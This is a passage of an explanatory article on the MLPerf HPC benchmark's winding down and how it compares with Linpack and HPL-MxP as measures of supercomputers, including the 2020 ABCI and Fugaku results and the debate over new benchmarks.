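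The HPC group planned to hand its code, data and rules to the Science group by 4 November 2024, before that year's SC conference. The MLPerf Training group could take OpenFold if it wanted. Murali Emani, the HPC group's co-chair, proposed keeping the old benchmarks at first, then working out how to replace them with current models.

According to minutes from MLCommons (2024), Fox told the Science group on 13 November that the handover had been postponed at the last minute so that MLCommons could consider other futures for the HPC group. By February 2025 the Science group was treating the merger as complete. Its minutes, published by MLCommons (2025), list the HPC code and the results of all four rounds among the group's materials. Members had also begun a catalog of scientific benchmarks from MLCommons and elsewhere.

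The group has since moved on to other work. MLCommons' *Meeting Notes* (2026) show that in March 2026 members discussed a proposed benchmark for the energy use of AI and supercomputing workloads, and how to respond to a Department of Energy funding call. Fox thought the call's topic on predicting computer performance was the best fit for their benchmark work. The agenda did not include a new HPC round.

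OpenFold did not move to MLPerf Training either. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists that suite's workloads up to v5.0, and NVIDIA lists seven for v5.1. None of them comes from MLPerf HPC.

Some centers kept using the old benchmarks privately. In May 2025 Javad Kasravi of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre presented CosmoFlow tests on JUWELS Booster. NVIDIA's staging program tried to start about 524,000 threads at once, so he limited it to 16,000. Staging then took 18.5 seconds, five seconds longer than on NVIDIA's Eos supercomputer.

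### MLPerf results around SC since 2023

MLCommons still publishes MLPerf Training results each November, close to the SC conference. Version 4.1 came out in 2024 and version 5.1 on 12 November 2025. The 2025 round had 20 submitters and 65 systems with 12 kinds of accelerator, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results*. In the same article, David Kanter of MLCommons said the community was focusing heavily on generative AI, to some extent at the expense of other applications.

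The latest round, v6.1, appeared on 16 November 2026, during the week of SC26. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) describes the round's workloads as language models, image generation, recommender systems and reinforcement learning. The largest entries, from NVIDIA and Microsoft Azure, each used 10,240 GPUs. NVIDIA cut the training time for the DeepSeek-V3 language model from 16 minutes to about four by using 1,024 of its new Vera Rubin GPUs instead of 256, which is close to a perfect speedup. Google (2026) published 10 results in the round, using its own TPU chips and NVIDIA GPUs.

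No MLPerf HPC round has followed v3.0. MLCommons still hosts the suite's results page, which lists v3.0 as the latest version of all four workloads. In September 2026 the MLCommons website menu linked to that page but no longer listed an HPC working group.

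## What did the suite show about a supercomputer that Linpack does not?

Linpack measures how fast a whole machine does one kind of arithmetic. MLPerf HPC measured how long a machine took to finish a training job, so its scores also depended on storage, the network, the software and the number of epochs the model needed. In 2020 the two benchmarks ranked Japan's two best-known supercomputers in opposite order.

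### How Linpack works

The High Performance Linpack benchmark (HPL) solves a system of n linear equations with n unknowns. It generates the coefficients randomly, so it needs no dataset. It calculates with 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits.

First the program factorizes the matrix of coefficients, which means splitting it into two triangular matrices. With these it can work out the unknowns one after another. The whole job takes about (2/3)n³ additions and multiplications, and the score is the number of operations per second:

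score ≈ (2/3)n³ ÷ time in seconds

*SC'25 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) reports that in 2025 the German supercomputer JUPITER ran Linpack for two hours and seven minutes at just over one exaflop (10¹⁸ operations per second). That comes to about 7.6 × 10²¹ operations, which implies a system of roughly 22.5 million equations. The coefficients alone would take about 4 PB of memory.

Submitters choose the problem size n. *Overview of the SCC25 Benchmarks* (DeRue and Hodak, 2025), a guide for a student contest at SC, recommends a problem that fills 80–90% of the memory on CPUs and often more on GPUs. Doubling n quadruples the data but multiplies the arithmetic by eight. On a problem as large as JUPITER's, the machine does about 15 million operations per coefficient, so the processors spend relatively little time waiting for data.

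LineShine, the Chinese machine that currently leads the TOP500, reached 2.198 exaflops on Linpack, about 80% of its theoretical peak according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). On HPCG, a benchmark limited mainly by memory speed, it reached 22 petaflops, or 0.8% of the peak.

### HPL-MxP

HPL-MxP solves the same kind of system but does most of the work at lower precision, which many modern chips handle much faster. It works like this:

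1. The program factorizes the matrix, usually with 16-bit numbers. This step contains nearly all the arithmetic.
2. It uses the factors to find an approximate solution.
3. It puts that solution back into the original equations and calculates the remaining error with 64-bit numbers.
4. It uses the factors again to calculate a correction, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the answer is as accurate as a 64-bit calculation would be.

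Each round of correction needs only on the order of n² operations, so the extra accuracy takes little computation. In the results table in TOP500's *Highlights* (2025), the US machine El Capitan scored 16.7 exaflops on HPL-MxP and 1.742 on Linpack, a ratio of 9.6. Fugaku, the only machine in the top ten without GPUs or similar accelerators, had the lowest ratio of the ten, at 4.5.

The choice of precision can therefore change how supercomputers rank. El Capitan still led HPL-MxP in November 2026, followed by Aurora and Frontier, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). LineShine, which has no accelerators, was not in the top three.

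| | Linpack | HPL-MxP | MLPerf HPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Solve a dense linear system | Solve a dense linear system | Train a scientific model |
| Problem size | Submitter's choice | Submitter's choice | Fixed model and dataset |
| Input | Random numbers | Random numbers | Up to about 9 TB from shared storage |
| Arithmetic | 64-bit | Mostly 16-bit or lower | Lower precision allowed |
| End of the run | Program has solved the system | Solution has 64-bit accuracy | Model reaches the quality target |
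| Score | Operations per second | Operations per second | Minutes, or models per minute |

Fujitsu (2020) similarly described HPL-AI, since renamed HPL-MxP, as a test of basic hardware such as the low-precision arithmetic units, and MLPerf HPC as a test of the whole system, including the software.

Two first-round CosmoFlow entries show that parts of a system other than its GPUs can affect training time. HAL and the GPU section of Cori each used 64 NVIDIA V100s and a batch size of 64, but HAL trained the model in 265.59 minutes and Cori took 364.73, or 37% longer. The two systems would probably have had similar Linpack scores, because GPUs do nearly all the computation in a Linpack run.

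Staging accounts for 16.5 minutes of Cori's time. Cori also had one CPU for every four GPUs, while HAL had one for every two. Farrell and colleagues think this partly explains why Cori processed examples more slowly. Luck probably played only a small part, because each score is an average of eight runs and should be accurate to about 4%.

### ABCI and Fugaku in 2020

Fugaku topped the TOP500 in November 2020 with a Linpack score of 442 petaflops, about 22 times ABCI's 19.9 petaflops (TOP500, 2020). But in the closed-division results of MLPerf HPC, released the same week, ABCI trained CosmoFlow about three times as fast as Fugaku.

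Neither team used its whole machine, so the training times don't contradict the Linpack scores. For a fairer comparison, the table gives estimated Linpack scores for the part of the machine each team used. These are scaled by the number of processors, though Linpack performance is only roughly proportional to that number.

| CosmoFlow entry | Share of machine | Estimated Linpack performance of that share (petaflops) | Time to train (minutes) |
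|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI, 512 GPUs, closed | 12% | 2.3 | 34.42 |
| Fugaku, 512 CPUs, closed | 0.3% | 1.4 | 268.77 |
| Fugaku, 8,192 CPUs, closed | 5% | 22.8 | 101.49 |
| ABCI, 2,048 GPUs, open | 47% | 9.4 | 13.21 |
| Fugaku, 16,384 CPUs, open | 10% | 45.6 | 30.07 |

In the larger closed entry, Fugaku had nearly ten times ABCI's Linpack performance but took three times as long. ABCI did about 29 times as much training per petaflop.

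Most of that gap came from splitting the job among so many processors. With 512 CPUs, Fugaku was behind by a factor of only about 4.7 per petaflop, and the poor returns from adding more widened the gap sixfold.

The remaining factor of 4.7 probably comes from the chips and the software. ABCI's GPUs have special units for low-precision arithmetic, and its team used them. HPL-MxP can show that kind of advantage, but it would not have shown Fugaku's difficulty in scaling up CosmoFlow, because a Linpack-type problem can grow with the machine.

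A year later, Fugaku came first in CosmoFlow throughput by training hundreds of models at once, so the earlier result doesn't make ABCI the better machine for all machine learning.

### The case for each measure

Linpack gives one number for a whole machine, and the TOP500 has collected these numbers since 1993. The task has stayed the same, so readers can follow progress over decades. The combined score of the 500 listed machines rose about eightfold between November 2020 and November 2026. MLPerf HPC has no comparable series, since even CosmoFlow's dataset changed after the first round.

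Linpack also runs on almost any computer. DeRue and Hodak report that the best student team at SC in 2024 reached 236.4 teraflops on a small cluster limited to 6 kW. LineShine's score on the same measure is about 9,300 times higher.

How well Linpack represents scientific work is more disputed. Farrell and colleagues, who were introducing an alternative benchmark, acknowledged that it shares many features with large scientific programs, such as dividing a problem among processors and relying heavily on linear algebra. Lockwood argues that most real programs are limited by memory speed, which Linpack hardly tests. He points out that systems with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rank higher on HPCG than on the TOP500. Lockwood works for VAST Data, which sells data storage, and says his job affected which problems he paid attention to at the conference.

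A score based on operations per second can also give a slower program a higher score. The team that won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, compared several versions of its tsunami-warning code on El Capitan. The fastest version ran at 5.2% of the processors' theoretical peak rate, while a slower one ran at 5.5%.

MLPerf HPC avoided this problem by timing a complete job. The logs separated staging, training and tests, so teams could also see how long each took. But the results were hard to summarize, because each workload had its own time and there was no overall ranking. A first place also meant less because there were so few entries. Russell noted that only two teams submitted DeepCAM results in the first round.

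MLPerf HPC measured only how quickly a machine could train a model. Every run stopped at the same quality target, so a faster machine produced about the same model sooner. For example, ABCI's CosmoFlow model was no better at cosmology than Fugaku's. A laboratory might use the time saved to train a larger model or try more ideas, but whether that led to better science would also depend on its data and methods.

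### Did buyers use it?

A supercomputing center can put a benchmark into a call for bids and compare how quickly vendors expect their systems to complete it. In November 2020, David Kanter of MLCommons told Russell that he thought over a billion dollars of bids had used MLPerf components. This was a rough estimate from someone promoting the benchmarks. It is also weak evidence that bids used MLPerf HPC, because that benchmark's first results had only just come out.

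Several of the first participants had future purchases in mind. NERSC described its entry as a step toward a standard way of benchmarking AI before its next machine, Perlmutter, arrived. The Texas Advanced Computing Center planned to apply what it learned to the design of later systems.

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre entered to find out what future machines would need. After its two CosmoFlow runs, it named storage close to the processors and communication between nodes as key areas for improvement. Linpack would have shown little about storage, because it doesn't read a dataset.

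A more recent example is a July 2025 talk by Matt Selensky and Olivia Hull to MLCommons' Science working group on using MLPerf for procurement at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) in Colorado, according to minutes from MLCommons (2025). NREL's own benchmark suite is called ESIF-HPC-4.

Because hardware was developing so quickly, one listener asked whether NREL had changed the suite between issuing its call and dealing with vendors. Another suggested checking that MLPerf stresses the parts of a system that matter more for AI than for conventional simulations. The minutes do not link NREL's suite to any of the four MLPerf HPC workloads. They show that NREL found MLPerf useful for buying a computer, which is weaker evidence for the HPC suite.

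### How much frontier AI computing did they cover?

Neither benchmark's results give good information about the computers used for the most advanced AI models, because submission is voluntary and most of the largest clusters belong to companies that don't take part.

None of the big cloud companies entered a cluster in MLPerf HPC. The TOP500 includes Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place with 561.2 petaflops, but Lockwood writes that AI companies and the largest cloud providers never really started submitting. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes running Linpack as a distraction for the owners of private clusters. A full run occupies the entire machine, often for hours, when it could be training models or serving customers.

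Some public machines are missing from the Top500 list too. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) named China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications among those that did not take part. LineShine first appeared on the list in June 2026, in first place.

The November 2026 TOP500 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and its top ten had not changed since June (TOP500, 2026). *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the low number to AI data centers taking up new hardware. According to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), the list's organizers also think growth has moved to "AI factories".

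The same article gives the combined score of all 500 systems as 19.57 exaflops, up 4.4% in six months. It also cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI:

- The AI chips installed worldwide are equivalent to more than 15 million of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs.
- The amount of AI computing power added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.
- Five US cloud companies controlled about 71% of the total at the end of 2025.

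Eagle has 14,400 H100s. The combined score of the TOP500 equals about 35 Eagles, while Epoch AI's estimate equals more than 1,000. The two figures are not directly comparable because many AI chips are weak at the 64-bit arithmetic that Linpack uses, but the list clearly leaves out most of the world's AI hardware.

Even if the companies had entered MLPerf HPC, the results would have shown only part of what their clusters could do. The suite's models were small, and the largest known GPU runs on a single model used only about 2,000 GPUs. Training a large language model requires far more processors to work together for weeks despite hardware failures. MLPerf HPC runs were too short to test that.

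### The debate about new benchmarks

The TOP500's organizers have acknowledged some of these problems. At SC in November 2025, they announced that control of the list would pass from Jack Dongarra, Horst Simon and Erich Strohmaier to SIGHPC, the supercomputing group of the Association for Computing Machinery. The three will remain on the steering committee. Lockwood hopes the change will bring new ideas about how to rank machines.

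One disagreement is over whether Linpack runs should be allowed to use low-precision arithmetic. The Ozaki scheme combines many low-precision calculations into a result as accurate as a 64-bit one, and on some chips this is faster than using the 64-bit hardware. The TOP500 rules forbid it in the main part of the Linpack calculation. Lockwood thinks the ban makes little sense today, since the answer is just as accurate. But allowing the scheme would change what the score measures and make comparisons with older machines harder.

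HPL-MxP has the opposite problem, because its rules did not specify which low precision to use. Japan's AIST ran it with both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic on ABCI 3.0, the successor to the ABCI of 2020, and the machine held sixth and tenth place at the same time.

In June 2026, a workshop at the ISC conference in Hamburg discussed the wider question of how to benchmark supercomputers. Four earlier sessions had each drawn more than 100 participants. ISC's *The Future of Benchmarks in Supercomputing* (2026) describes existing benchmarks as less representative of new work that combines simulation, data science and AI. The workshop's topics included cost, energy use, data storage, how quickly benchmarks can change, and whether they are meant for ranking, designing or marketing machines.

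These aims conflict because a benchmark based on real applications has to change as the applications do, which interrupts the kind of long series of results that makes the TOP500 useful. In 2021, Farrell and colleagues described another trade-off, between tests that resemble users' real work and tests that isolate one feature of a machine. MLPerf HPC's tests were closer to real work, but that didn't attract enough teams to keep the benchmark going.

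One way around the problem is to use several benchmarks together. In the 2025 student contest at SC, teams had to run Linpack, HPL-MxP and MLPerf Inference on the same hardware and stay within 10 kW. In the contest, MLPerf Inference measured how quickly a trained language model answered questions.
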